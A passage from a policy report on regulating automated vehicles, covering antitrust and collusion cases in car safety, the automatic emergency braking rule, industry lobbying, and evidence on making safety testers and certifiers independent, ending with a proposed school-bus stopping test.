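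If an email surfaced in which Waymo asked for the sensor clause in order to keep Tesla out, Tesla would have a powerful political argument but almost certainly no antitrust claim. The same rule protects Tesla's own 4,000 emails. It also limits *Allied Tube*, because the plastic pipe maker recovered only for sales it lost when the association refused to approve its product, and did not seek damages for the effects of states adopting the code. If NHTSA incorporated a rigged private standard into a federal rule, antitrust law probably would not reach much of the resulting harm.

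The Safety Act protects a rival somewhat better at the federal level. NHTSA believes it may regulate only performance, so it would have trouble copying New Jersey's list of sensors, and the rival could ask a court to review the agency's reasons. But the choice of test can exclude a rival without mentioning its hardware. A test with a dark object on an unlit road at 45 miles per hour would favor cars with lidar. A test on streets that the companies had not mapped beforehand would favor Tesla over Waymo, which prepares detailed maps of its service areas. Both situations occur on real roads, so each company could argue on safety grounds for the test that favors it.

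### Questions that separate a safety rule from an exclusionary one

No single question settles the matter, because an honest safety rule often shuts someone out. The 1972 airbag dispute shows that even a very useful device can start as a requirement that manufacturers call impossible. But the answers to these questions should shift one's view, and legislators and officials could ask most of them before they vote:

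1. What harm would the rule prevent, and do the excluded vehicles cause more of it? New Jersey could require Tesla to hand over its driverless mileage and crash records before deciding.
2. Could the excluded company comply by achieving the same result in another way? Under the federal brake proposal, any mechanism that stops the vehicle in the required distance will do, whereas a camera-only car has no such option in New Jersey.
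3. Is each part of the requirement necessary? Supporters of a second backup sensor should be able to describe situations in which one backup would fail, and how often they occur.
4. Who proposed the wording, and what did the earlier drafts contain? If a committee published the suggestions it received with the names of those who sent them, nobody would have to guess how the sensor clause got into the bill.
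5. What does the rule cost the companies that support it? A company that backs a requirement it finds expensive is probably more sincere than one that already complies. It may still profit if its rival's costs rise by much more.
6. When will someone have to justify the rule again? New Jersey's pilot would last three years, and the law would expire once the state had reported on it, which limits the damage if cameras turn out to be enough. The Clean Air Act's sulfur requirement had no such date.

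## Rules that the whole industry finds easy to meet

Companies willing to use a safety rule against each other can still agree that it should be easy to meet. A company that spends more on safety than its rivals has to recover the money from customers who may not notice the difference.

Suppose two robotaxi companies each make $100 million a year. Either could spend $20 million a year on making its cars much safer around schools. If only one of them does, it attracts enough riders to take $30 million of profit from the other.

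| | B spends | B does not spend |
|---|---|---|
| A spends | A $80m, B $80m | A $110m, B $70m |
| A does not spend | A $70m, B $110m | A $100m, B $100m |

Each company does better by spending, whatever the other does, so both spend and both make $80 million. If they agreed not to spend, each would make $100 million and children would be less safe. The agreement would be unstable, because either company could gain $10 million by breaking it. Regular meetings at which engineers described their plans would help them keep the agreement. So would an official standard that let both companies advertise their cars as compliant, because riders would then have less reason to look for the company that did more.

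If riders cannot tell the difference at all, neither company will spend the money, with or without an agreement. Only a rule would make them spend it, and both would have a reason to oppose the rule. But they might not oppose it very hard, because if all companies have to pay, they can all raise their fares.

Most ways of keeping a standard low are legal. An industry can ask for a threshold that all its members already meet, or for many years to comply. It can make a voluntary pledge so that a rule seems unnecessary, or ask Congress to stop the states from demanding more. But an agreement between competitors not to exceed the minimum can break antitrust law, and carmakers have been accused of this in both the United States and Europe.

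### Smog devices

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing equipment to reduce smog. The automakers had shared their patents without royalties since 1955, which can speed up research. But the department alleged that they had also agreed to install new devices only on dates they all accepted and to limit publicity about their progress.

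A California law made exhaust controls compulsory on new cars once a state board had approved at least two devices. The carmakers said they could not fit such controls before the 1967 models. In June 1964 the board approved four devices, all from outside companies, which made controls compulsory on the 1966 models. The carmakers then managed to equip those models with their own designs.

The case ended in late 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. The companies admitted nothing, but they promised not to hold back the development of pollution controls and had to license their existing patents without royalties. For ten years they also could not make joint statements to regulators about emission standards without the regulators' permission. Several cities and states objected to the settlement because they wanted the evidence presented at a trial, but they lost.

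Because there was no trial, most of the alleged agreement remains unproved. But the events of 1964 are public, and they are a good reason to be careful when a whole industry says something cannot be done in time. The regulator found out otherwise only because it had other suppliers to ask.

### Airbags

Carmakers campaigned against the airbag mostly in the open. NHTSA first raised the idea of automatic crash protection in 1969. In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford complained about safety rules to President Nixon in the Oval Office, and the government soon postponed the requirement for automatic protection. It let carmakers instead fit an interlock that stopped the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated the interlock, and in 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring it.

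The industry still cites the interlock as a warning. In *Written Testimony of Hilary Cain*, Cain (2026) told a House subcommittee on behalf of Auto Innovators, the carmakers' association, that it had damaged public trust and set back wider safety efforts. That is a fair warning about rules the public isn't ready to accept. But Ford had promoted the interlock as an alternative to the airbag, so the episode is also a warning about the alternatives that companies propose.

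A 1977 rule would have required airbags or automatic seat belts starting with 1982 models, but the Reagan administration revoked it in 1981. Carmakers planned to comply mainly with automatic belts that owners could detach, so NHTSA concluded that the rule might save few lives. In *State Farm*, a 1983 case brought by insurers, all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags. The majority wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". The carmakers' choice of a weak way to comply was a reason for NHTSA to tighten the rule, or at least to explain why it wouldn't.

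In 1984 the government issued a new rule, to be phased in from the 1987 models. The government promised to drop it if states with two thirds of the population passed seat belt laws that met federal criteria, and carmakers paid for a campaign to pass them. Too few of the laws met the criteria, so the rule stayed. The campaign probably still saved many lives, because people in states with belt laws wear belts more often. Chrysler then began to advertise airbags, and other companies followed. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars from the 1998 models.

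NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017. The companies were partly right, since early airbags killed nearly 300 people, many of them children or adults not wearing seat belts. A phase-in let engineers find some of those problems while few cars had airbags. The delay of almost thirty years between the first notice and a requirement for every new car is harder to defend.

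### Diesel exhaust

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, or €875 million in total. Daimler would have owed about €727 million, but it paid nothing because it had reported the arrangement.

The case concerned systems that remove nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but requires more frequent refills or a bigger tank. From 2009 to 2014, engineers from the three groups met regularly, agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should go between refills, and shared estimates of how much AdBlue the cars would use. Each group could then be fairly sure that the others would not sell a car that cleaned its exhaust much better than the law required.

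The Commission had never before punished a cartel purely for limiting technical development, without any price fixing or dividing up of customers. The decision did not concern the software that Volkswagen used to cheat in emissions tests. All three companies admitted their part. BMW stressed that the Commission had dropped much of its original case.

The Commission also told the companies that it did not object to them standardizing the neck of the AdBlue tank, discussing quality standards for the fluid or developing a shared software platform for dosing it. These kinds of cooperation don't limit how clean a company can make its cars.

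### Emergency braking, from a pledge to a rule

In 2016, NHTSA and the IIHS, the insurers' research group, brokered a deal in which 20 carmakers promised to fit automatic emergency braking to at least 95 percent of their vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that Stellantis was the last company to reach the final goal, which covered vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds.

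The tests were easy to pass. A system had to slow the car by 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour, or by 5 miles per hour in both. A car that approached an obstacle at 25 and hit it at 15 would qualify. Neither test involved pedestrians. The 95 percent threshold applied to all of a company's vehicles together, so a company could have left more than 5 percent of its heavy pickups and vans without the system, although Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis equipped all of theirs.

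The pledge still did a lot of good. Earlier IIHS research found that cars with emergency braking and a warning system have about half as many police-reported rear-end crashes. In 2016 NHTSA expected the pledge to make the technology standard three years sooner than a rule could. But the pledge also took the place of a rule. Consumer groups, including the Center for Auto Safety, petitioned for a binding rule in January 2016, and NHTSA refused a year later, partly because the companies had already promised to act. Congress ordered a rule in 2021.

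The rule that followed in 2024, FMVSS No. 127, is far stricter. It requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA expected it to save at least 360 lives a year. Most cars on sale could not meet these requirements, whereas the 20 companies in the pledge had agreed on a threshold that their existing systems could reach.

The industry resisted the automatic emergency braking rule. According to NHTSA (2025), the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, Toyota, Volkswagen and a small sports-car maker petitioned the agency to reconsider, and it clarified the text but refused several changes. The Alliance sued on January 17, 2025. In *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), it calls the technology "game-changing" but asks the court to throw out the rule. According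 to Insurance Journal (2025), the group's main argument is that stopping from 62 miles per hour without contact is "practically impossible with available technology."

The court has not ruled. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), by the law firm Nelson Mullins, says that the suit is on hold and that the transportation department told the court in March 2026 it was preparing to amend the rule. On November 24 NHTSA proposed the two-year delay, to September 2031 for large carmakers and September 2032 for small ones. If the delay takes effect, the first systems will become compulsory nearly ten years after Congress's order.

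NHTSA may also weaken the standard itself. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency asks for comments on whether the core of the rule is practicable and on the danger of cars braking for no reason. It cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) opposes any weakening and points out that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking.

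The 90 percent figure is weak evidence that carmakers could comply on time, because a system can count as emergency braking and still do very little at 62 miles per hour. Better evidence is NHTSA's remark, when it issued the rule, that one car already on sale, a Toyota Corolla, met the requirements. The agency's newer tests suggest that the rest of the industry hasn't caught up. The problem may be hard, or companies may spend less on meeting a deadline they expect to be postponed. NHTSA's explanation, that the technology has progressed less than expected, is consistent with both.

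If the estimate of 360 lives is right, exempting two model years would lead to roughly 720 additional deaths over the time those cars are in use. The number would be lower if companies improved their systems anyway, and false braking would reduce the benefit of an early deadline.

### When a floor becomes a ceiling

Federal vehicle standards are minimums that companies may exceed, but preemption stops state and local governments from requiring more, except in vehicles they buy for themselves. If the federal driving test consisted of five approaches to a stopped school bus, California could not require 59.

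California could make carmakers control smog sooner than they had planned in 1964 because no federal rule prevented it. When Congress took over car emission standards in 1967, it let California apply for permission to keep stricter ones. The Safety Act has no such exception. A low federal driving standard would therefore remove the kind of state pressure that made carmakers act faster in the 1960s.

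Lawsuits can usually push companies above the minimum too, except where a rule was meant to leave them a choice. Alexis Geier hit a tree in a 1987 Honda Accord that had no airbag and argued that Honda should have fitted one. In *Geier v. American Honda*, the Supreme Court rejected the claim by five votes to four, because the 1984 rule had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraint systems and time to introduce them. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court allowed a similar claim about a rear seat with only a lap belt, because letting carmakers choose the type of belt had not been an important aim of the rule.

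The wording of a driving standard could affect lawsuits. If NHTSA wrote that it wanted companies to remain free to choose how many remote workers they employ, for example, someone injured by a stranded robotaxi might not be able to argue that the company should have employed more. A company worried about lawsuits would ask for such a sentence in the agency's explanation of the rule, where few people would notice it.

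### What the industry asked Congress for

Three business groups made their case to Congress at the start of 2026. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA) represents 30 or so companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Uber, Aurora, Ford and General Motors. Farrah (2026), in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, its chief executive, asked senators in February for a law under which:

- Manufacturers would write a safety case and show it to NHTSA on request. They would go on certifying their own vehicles.
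- The safety case would explain how the system handles a short list of competencies, such as responding to emergency vehicles and obeying traffic law.
- A national database would collect crashes above "a meaningful minimum damage threshold", with strict protection for confidential business information.
- Companies could carry paying passengers and freight in vehicles that they were still testing and that did not meet every federal standard.

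Farrah also wanted more money for NHTSA and plans for dealing with emergency crews, so the association was not simply asking for less oversight. But its members would find most of the list easy to meet. Waymo and Aurora already write safety cases, and no item on it includes a pass mark. Farrah said that many of the association's priorities were already in the SELF DRIVE Act, the House bill that would make each company set its own acceptance criteria.

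The carmakers' association supported the same bill. Cain called it a significant step and said its crash database should inform future federal performance rules, which she described as needed. She also asked Congress to avoid one-off mandates, leave enough lead time for the industry's long product cycles, and modernize "legacy standards". Her examples include the emergency braking standard, which dates from 2024 and which no carmaker has yet had to meet.

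The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) focuses on state laws. It says 34 states have laws on automated vehicles and warns that this patchwork could slow deployment and make the roads less safe.

### The objections

Brooks, of the Center for Auto Safety, told the House subcommittee that the bill had preemption backwards. Congress normally displaces state law to protect federal rules from conflict, but this bill would take power from the states when no federal rule on driving existed. He called the safety case "a quiz that the manufacturers write themselves" and also grade.

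He also disliked relying on voluntary industry standards, since any company can ignore one when it becomes inconvenient. The emergency braking pledge is a partial counterexample, because all 20 companies kept it. But it had a clear target, a deadline and the backing of two outside organizations, and it required very little of them.

Brooks raised two issues that the industry's proposals leave out. The first is that robotaxi companies could make passengers agree to private arbitration. With state rules gone, an injured passenger might then have no public way to hold the company to account. The second is that the bill covers only Level 3 and above, so carmakers could keep selling Level 2 systems without meeting any of its requirements. AVIA's testimony carefully distinguishes driverless cars from driver assistance but proposes no new rules for driver assistance.

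Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026) reports that all 11 Democrats on the subcommittee voted against the bill in February and thought it overrode state authority prematurely. The National Governors Association had similar concerns. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) adds that unions opposed it, which may have been as much about driving jobs as safety. The timing was also bad for the industry, because a Waymo had struck a child near a school in Santa Monica the month before. The other 11 bills that day, several of them from Democrats, passed by voice vote, so the party was not against federal safety law in general.

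Its members objected mainly to what states would get in exchange for giving up their power to refuse a vehicle. A state would reasonably want to know what the federal government would check instead, and the bill provided only for a document that NHTSA might not read.

### The best case for the industry

The companies' strongest argument is that delay could lead to more deaths. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites its own study, which estimated that widespread use of driverless cars could prevent 12,000 deaths a year, around three in ten American road deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, compared introducing automated cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. Under almost all its assumptions, waiting led to more deaths in the long run, sometimes hundreds of thousands more.

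These estimates are for a country full of driverless cars, which does not exist yet. Human drivers would have had about three or four deaths over Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, while Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. A stricter test would therefore lead to few additional deaths in its first year, but it could lead to many if it slowed the growth of a safer technology for a decade. The argument also assumes that the cars are safer. The evidence for that is good for Waymo, and a test is meant to find out whether it is true of the others. The argument supports starting with a modest standard that NHTSA later raises, but federal standards tend to stay unchanged for years.

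One national rule would also let a developer build one product, and a state with few experts would not have to judge software on its own. Cain says that companies sometimes face different requirements from street to street. But state laws can also help business. Farrah counts 26 states with laws that allow driverless cars to operate, and he praised them and hoped for more.

Finally, the leading companies say they want strict rules because the whole industry suffers when one company's car kills somebody. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018, Toyota and Nvidia suspended their own tests on public roads. The share of American drivers who told AAA they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 to 73 percent within a few months. Careful companies therefore have good reason to want rules that keep careless ones off the road.

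A company has less reason to want a rule that its own cars might fail, as Waymo's might have failed a construction-zone test in 2026. Fear of a shared scandal should lead companies to support a standard somewhat above the worst competitor's performance and comfortably below their own. That is better than no standard, and it might be good enough for a first one.

### Where the companies disagree, and what would count as collusion

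A secret agreement to keep driving tests easy would be difficult to organize because the companies want different things. Tesla is not on AVIA's member list, and Auto Innovators represents every major American carmaker except Tesla (Noble, *Auto lobby sues Biden administration over automatic emergency braking rule*). Tesla would also gain the most by undercutting others on cost. Waymo publishes its mileage and would look good if everyone had to, while a company with a worse record or very few miles would not. Waymo would also gain from strict tests that its rivals fail. Ford, General Motors and Honda sell cars with driver assistance and Waymo does not, so the carmakers have more to lose from any rule that extends to Level 2.

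There seems to be no public evidence that companies have secretly agreed on what a driving test should leave out or how well their vehicles should perform. The industry has lobbied together openly, through testimony, letters and a coalition called United for Autonomy, whose members include AVIA, Auto Innovators, the Chamber and several disability groups. Antitrust law protects joint lobbying even if the aim is a weak rule. Few companies publish their mileage, but each has its own reasons to keep the number private, so this is not evidence of an agreement either.

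The European diesel case suggests which agreements between competitors would be a problem under antitrust law. Companies could safely agree on a common format for crash data or a standard dummy of a school bus. They could also publish best practices, as the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium does, because outsiders can read and criticize them. But if their engineers agreed in private that missing one school bus in 200 was acceptable, and that none of them would spend money on doing better, that would closely resemble the agreement on AdBlue tanks. A promise not to release safety figures that made the others look bad would resemble it too.

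The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because such agreements are hard to see from outside. The Justice Department used a grand jury to investigate the smog case, and the Commission learned of its case from Daimler, one of the participants. American law also offers leniency to the first company that reports a cartel, so if the developers ever made such a deal, each would have a good reason to confess before the others did.

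## How to make testing and certification independent

Even a strict driving test does little good if the company taking it can influence the tester. Someone has to choose the tester, pay it, check its work, write the test, publish the results and hear appeals, and a company could gain influence through any of these jobs. Nobody seems to have compared ways of certifying automated driving systems, so the evidence has to come from other fields, mainly pollution audits, smog checks, diesel cars and aircraft.

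### Choosing and paying the tester

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily have had to send the regulator a yearly report from a private auditor, who visits three times and measures the factory's air and water pollution. The factory chose and paid the auditor. The rules let the regulator decertify auditors who cheated and barred audit firms from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories were paying about $480 for an audit that often cost around $800 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements.

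Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system on 473 factories over two years. About half of the factories, which the researchers picked at random, came under these rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor by lot, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, about $900, which was enough to cover the measurements.
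- Engineering colleges, which never audited factories of this class themselves, repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some of those factories without telling the auditors, so the researchers could compare the reports with actual pollution in both groups.

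Audits under the old system were unreliable. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the reported readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal. Under the new rules, that share fell to roughly 5 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

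About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. But the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The reductions came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest testing changes what a company does only if a bad result hurts the company, and a recall that a software update can fix may cost it very little.

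The experiment tested all the parts together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, although the researchers had not randomized that change. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor on a fixed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat readings would be less effective if factories could still choose a lenient auditor.

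Smog checks show what happens when customers choose their tester. New York State fixes the price of a check, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less, but it can attract them by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million checks at 11,423 New York stations between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7 percent of cars failed on average, that means the station passed about one more in every 100 cars that should have failed.

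Stations had an incentive to be lenient, because a driver whose car failed was 11 percent less likely to come back the next year. Newly opened stations were more lenient than established ones. Stations that checked only their own organization's vehicles, such as a city's fleet, did not become more lenient when there were more stations nearby, which is good evidence that competition for customers made other stations lenient.

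The effect was much larger in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may run inspections in each area. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to study what happened when the government let in another firm. Vehicles became nearly 10 percentage points more likely to pass at the existing firm's stations. For the smog check alone, the pass rate rose from 90 to about 95 percent, so stations rejected about half as many polluting cars. The rise began about half a year before the new firm opened, and air pollution in the area later increased by about 20 percent.

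Barahona and colleagues think the effect in New York is small because almost every station there already had rivals, and most of the leniency appears when a station gets its first rival. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has several competing firms, they also found almost no effect. They recommend either having the government choose a single inspection firm for each area by public tender or assigning drivers to stations.

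These results are evidence against letting each ADS developer choose from a list of approved laboratories. A New York garage that failed a car risked losing one driver's repair business, but a laboratory that failed a robotaxi company could lose much of its income. Europe already has a version of this problem, because a carmaker can choose which country to apply to for approval and usually which technical service to use there.

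### Volkswagen

Volkswagen chose and paid the companies, called technical services, that tested its diesel cars for European approval authorities before the cars went on sale. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of breaking American emissions limits, and the company admitted that it had installed a "defeat device" in 11 million vehicles worldwide. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) describes how the device switched on the emissions controls when it detected a laboratory test and switched them off on the road.

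The conflict of interest was real, but it is probably not why the fraud worked. The software would have fooled an honest laboratory too, and it did fool the American system, in which the EPA has its own laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University, funded by a nonprofit research group, found the problem by testing the cars on ordinary roads instead, with measuring equipment on board. In 2014 they reported nitrogen oxide emissions up to 35 times the legal limit. The European Commission's own research center had pointed out a large gap between laboratory and road emissions in 2011, but the official test was still done in the laboratory when the scandal broke.

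The EU answered with a new road test for emissions and a new law on approvals, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), which has applied since September 2020. Its main repairs are:

- The Commission can test vehicles itself, suspend or withdraw an approval, and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. It also reviews the work of the national approval authorities.
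- Each country must test a minimum number of vehicles already on the market, as Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation, records. The minimum is one test for every 40,000 new registrations.
- According to a European Parliament summary, if a technical service has no accreditation, a team from at least two other countries and the Commission must assess it.
- Technical services have a right and a duty to inspect factories without warning.

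National authorities still appoint the technical services, and carmakers still pay them. The Commission's original proposal would have broken that financial link, but the final law did not. The EU has strengthened the checks without changing who pays, which is roughly the Gujarat package without its first two parts. The checks have more force than Gujarat's did, because a fine of €30,000 per vehicle could ruin a carmaker. But one test for every 40,000 cars means only about 70 tests a year in Germany. The road test has the better record so far. The European Court of Auditors found that it had already significantly reduced nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars.

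### Boeing's employees as federal inspectors

American aircraft certification goes further than Europe's car approvals by letting the manufacturer's own employees act for the government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows companies such as Boeing to set up a unit whose members review designs and sign findings on the agency's behalf. The company pays them. The FAA has always had too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it concentrates on what it considers most important and delegates the rest.

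Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight-control software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had made the software about four times as powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know this.

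The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, cited a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, while the 737 MAX was going through certification. Among the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA and answered the survey, 39 percent had perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Delegation was only part of the problem. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the plane's software, and a company can deceive an outside inspector too.

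Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer picks for its unit and assign its own staff to advise the unit's members. A manager who interferes with the members' work can face a civil penalty. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical new features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot.

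The Act also set up an expert panel, which found in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganized unit made it harder for managers to interfere, but that they could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions. This was predictable, because the inspectors were still on the company's payroll. The FAA also took back one task entirely. From late 2019 until September 2025, its own inspectors issued the final safety certificate for every new 737 MAX, after which the agency began sharing the job with Boeing again. The FAA evidently could find the staff for one well-defined task once the public demanded it.

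Carmakers' engineers have less independence than Boeing's unit, since under self-certification they do not act for the government. Congress could require a named engineer to sign the results of a driving test and penalize any manager who pressured that engineer. This would be cheap but, judging by the evidence from Boeing, a weak substitute for an outside tester.

### Crash ratings

Consumer crash ratings avoid part of the problem because the tester can buy a car without asking its maker. NHTSA has run a publicly funded program since the late 1970s, and IIHS runs another, funded by insurers. Euro NCAP began publishing results in 1997. Its members include governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers, although carmakers can pay to have their own models tested.

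Ratings can change designs quickly. When Euro NCAP published its first results, carmakers complained that the tests were so severe that no car could earn four stars. A Volvo earned them within months. In 2012 IIHS introduced a test in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier, and just three of the first 11 luxury models performed acceptably or better. Manufacturers then strengthened their cars, but mostly on the driver's side, which was the side IIHS rated. In 2016 the institute ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings, and only one did well. IIHS then began rating the passenger's side too.

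The ratings also appear to reflect how well cars protect people in real crashes. In a 2011 IIHS study, drivers of cars with the best side-impact rating were 70 percent less likely to die in a driver-side crash than drivers of cars with the worst. No test of automated driving has similar evidence behind it yet.

Insurers have good reason to want accurate ratings, because they pay for crashes. Their interests could diverge from the public's if robotaxi companies insure themselves and take customers away from ordinary car insurance, but IIHS's favorable findings on Waymo suggest this has not biased it so far. Carmakers have more influence over NHTSA's rating program. In 2024 the agency decided to add four driver-assistance technologies to its ratings, starting with 2026 models, but in 2025 it postponed the change by a year after the carmakers' association asked for more time.

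The U.S. House of Representatives' *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), in the version a subcommittee approved in February, would give the industry a larger formal role. Manufacturers could test their own cars and report the results to the ratings program. A committee would recommend which technologies to rate, with seven of its 18 seats held by carmakers, parts makers and technology providers, and four by safety groups and crash victims' representatives. The committee would be exempt from the federal law that requires balanced membership and open meetings. The bill could help independence, though, by requiring the committee to study whether a nonprofit or a public-private partnership should run the ratings instead of NHTSA.

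Both IIHS and Euro NCAP now grade assisted driving. In March 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 systems that steer and control speed while the driver watches. It checked whether the car notices an inattentive driver, how it gets the driver's attention and what it does if the driver doesn't respond. It rated one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Euro NCAP has graded such systems since 2020. That year it gave Tesla's Model 3 only a moderate grade despite strong technical performance, because the car did too little to keep the driver engaged. These tests are useful for Level 2 systems, but they concern the driver as much as the car. None of the three programs seems to rate how well a driverless vehicle drives, and they mostly test cars the public can buy, so it is hard for them to obtain a robotaxi that is not for sale.

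### Writing the test, publishing results and hearing appeals

The evidence on these three choices is thinner. Europe's road test for diesel cars shows that the people who set a test's pass mark can lack independence even if no company has a vote. The legal limit for nitrogen oxides, measured in the laboratory, was 80 milligrams per kilometer. The European Commission first proposed a temporary road limit of 128, but governments agreed on 168, more than twice the laboratory limit. They did so a few weeks after the Volkswagen scandal broke, despite intense public pressure, and several of them had large car industries to protect.

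A strict pass mark also achieves little if the tester can adjust the reading. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied a state that tightened its emissions limits for existing cars. More than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the limits changed, too soon for repairs to be a likely explanation. Basing results on instrument measurements, as the courts already require for federal standards, removes much of the tester's discretion.

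Publishing test results matters mainly because outsiders find problems that official testers miss. University researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions on the road. In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded Waymo's cars passing illegally about 20 times, sometimes after the company had updated its software to fix the problem. In both cases, the measurements came from people who did not have the manufacturer as a customer. If a regulator publishes every test run, with the software version, outsiders can more easily notice when a car's behavior on the road doesn't match its official result.

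If NHTSA believes a vehicle breaks a standard, the manufacturer can already respond before the agency decides, challenge a recall order in court, or ask NHTSA to excuse the recall because the violation has no real effect on safety. Other people have fewer options. Anyone can petition NHTSA to investigate, and the agency is supposed to answer within 120 days, but a federal appeals court held in 1988 that judges cannot review a refusal. A school district that disagreed with a passing grade therefore could not appeal if NHTSA refused to investigate.

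The House bill would automatically grant a company's exemption if NHTSA did not decide on a complete request within a year. NHTSA's reviews have been slow enough to justify a deadline. But automatic approval makes the public bear the risk when the agency is short of staff, and it rewards applicants whose requests are hard to assess. A better remedy would be to let the company ask a court to order a decision.

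### A certificate for stopping at school buses

The table applies these lessons to one behavioral competency, stopping for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. The entries on US law assume that NHTSA first issues a safety standard that includes a test of this competency.

| Step | How it could work | Does US law allow it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Write the test | NHTSA sets ranges of conditions with school transport officials, police and companies, and publishes each suggestion with its sender's name | Yes |
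| Predict the results | The company tests its own vehicle, certifies it and files a predicted result for every combination | Certifying, yes; filing predictions, probably |
| Choose the laboratory | NHTSA draws one by lot from those that have done no work for any ADS developer in three years | Yes, for checks after sale |
| Pay the laboratory | NHTSA pays a flat fee | Yes, from its budget; a levy on companies would need Congress |
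| Run the test | The laboratory draws 60 combinations on the day | Yes, if NHTSA can obtain the vehicle |
| Check the laboratory | A second laboratory repeats 12 runs without warning, and pay depends on the match | Yes, through NHTSA's contracts |
| Publish | NHTSA releases every run, with video and software version, within 30 days | Mostly; the company could claim that some details are confidential |
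| Act on a failure | NHTSA seeks a recall | Yes, but it cannot block the vehicle before sale |
| Hear appeals | The company can have a failed run repeated at a third laboratory; a school district can demand a new test by submitting camera footage | The company's part, yes; a district can only petition |

Suppose the standard covers 12 bus models, seven approach speeds from 15 to 45 miles per hour, both directions of travel, day and night, and three degrees of obstruction, from a clear view to a bus half hidden behind a truck. That makes 1,008 combinations. The vehicle must stop a set distance from the bus and stay there until the stop arm folds in. NHTSA would have to pick one distance, because state laws differ.

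The idea of having companies file predictions comes from Euro NCAP's tests of automatic braking. The manufacturer predicts how the car will do at each point in a grid of speeds and positions, the laboratory tests a random sample, and Euro NCAP adjusts the whole score by the difference between the predictions and the results. A company that exaggerates therefore loses points across the grid. For school buses, the predictions would mostly come from the company's simulator, so the same 60 runs would also test the simulator's accuracy.

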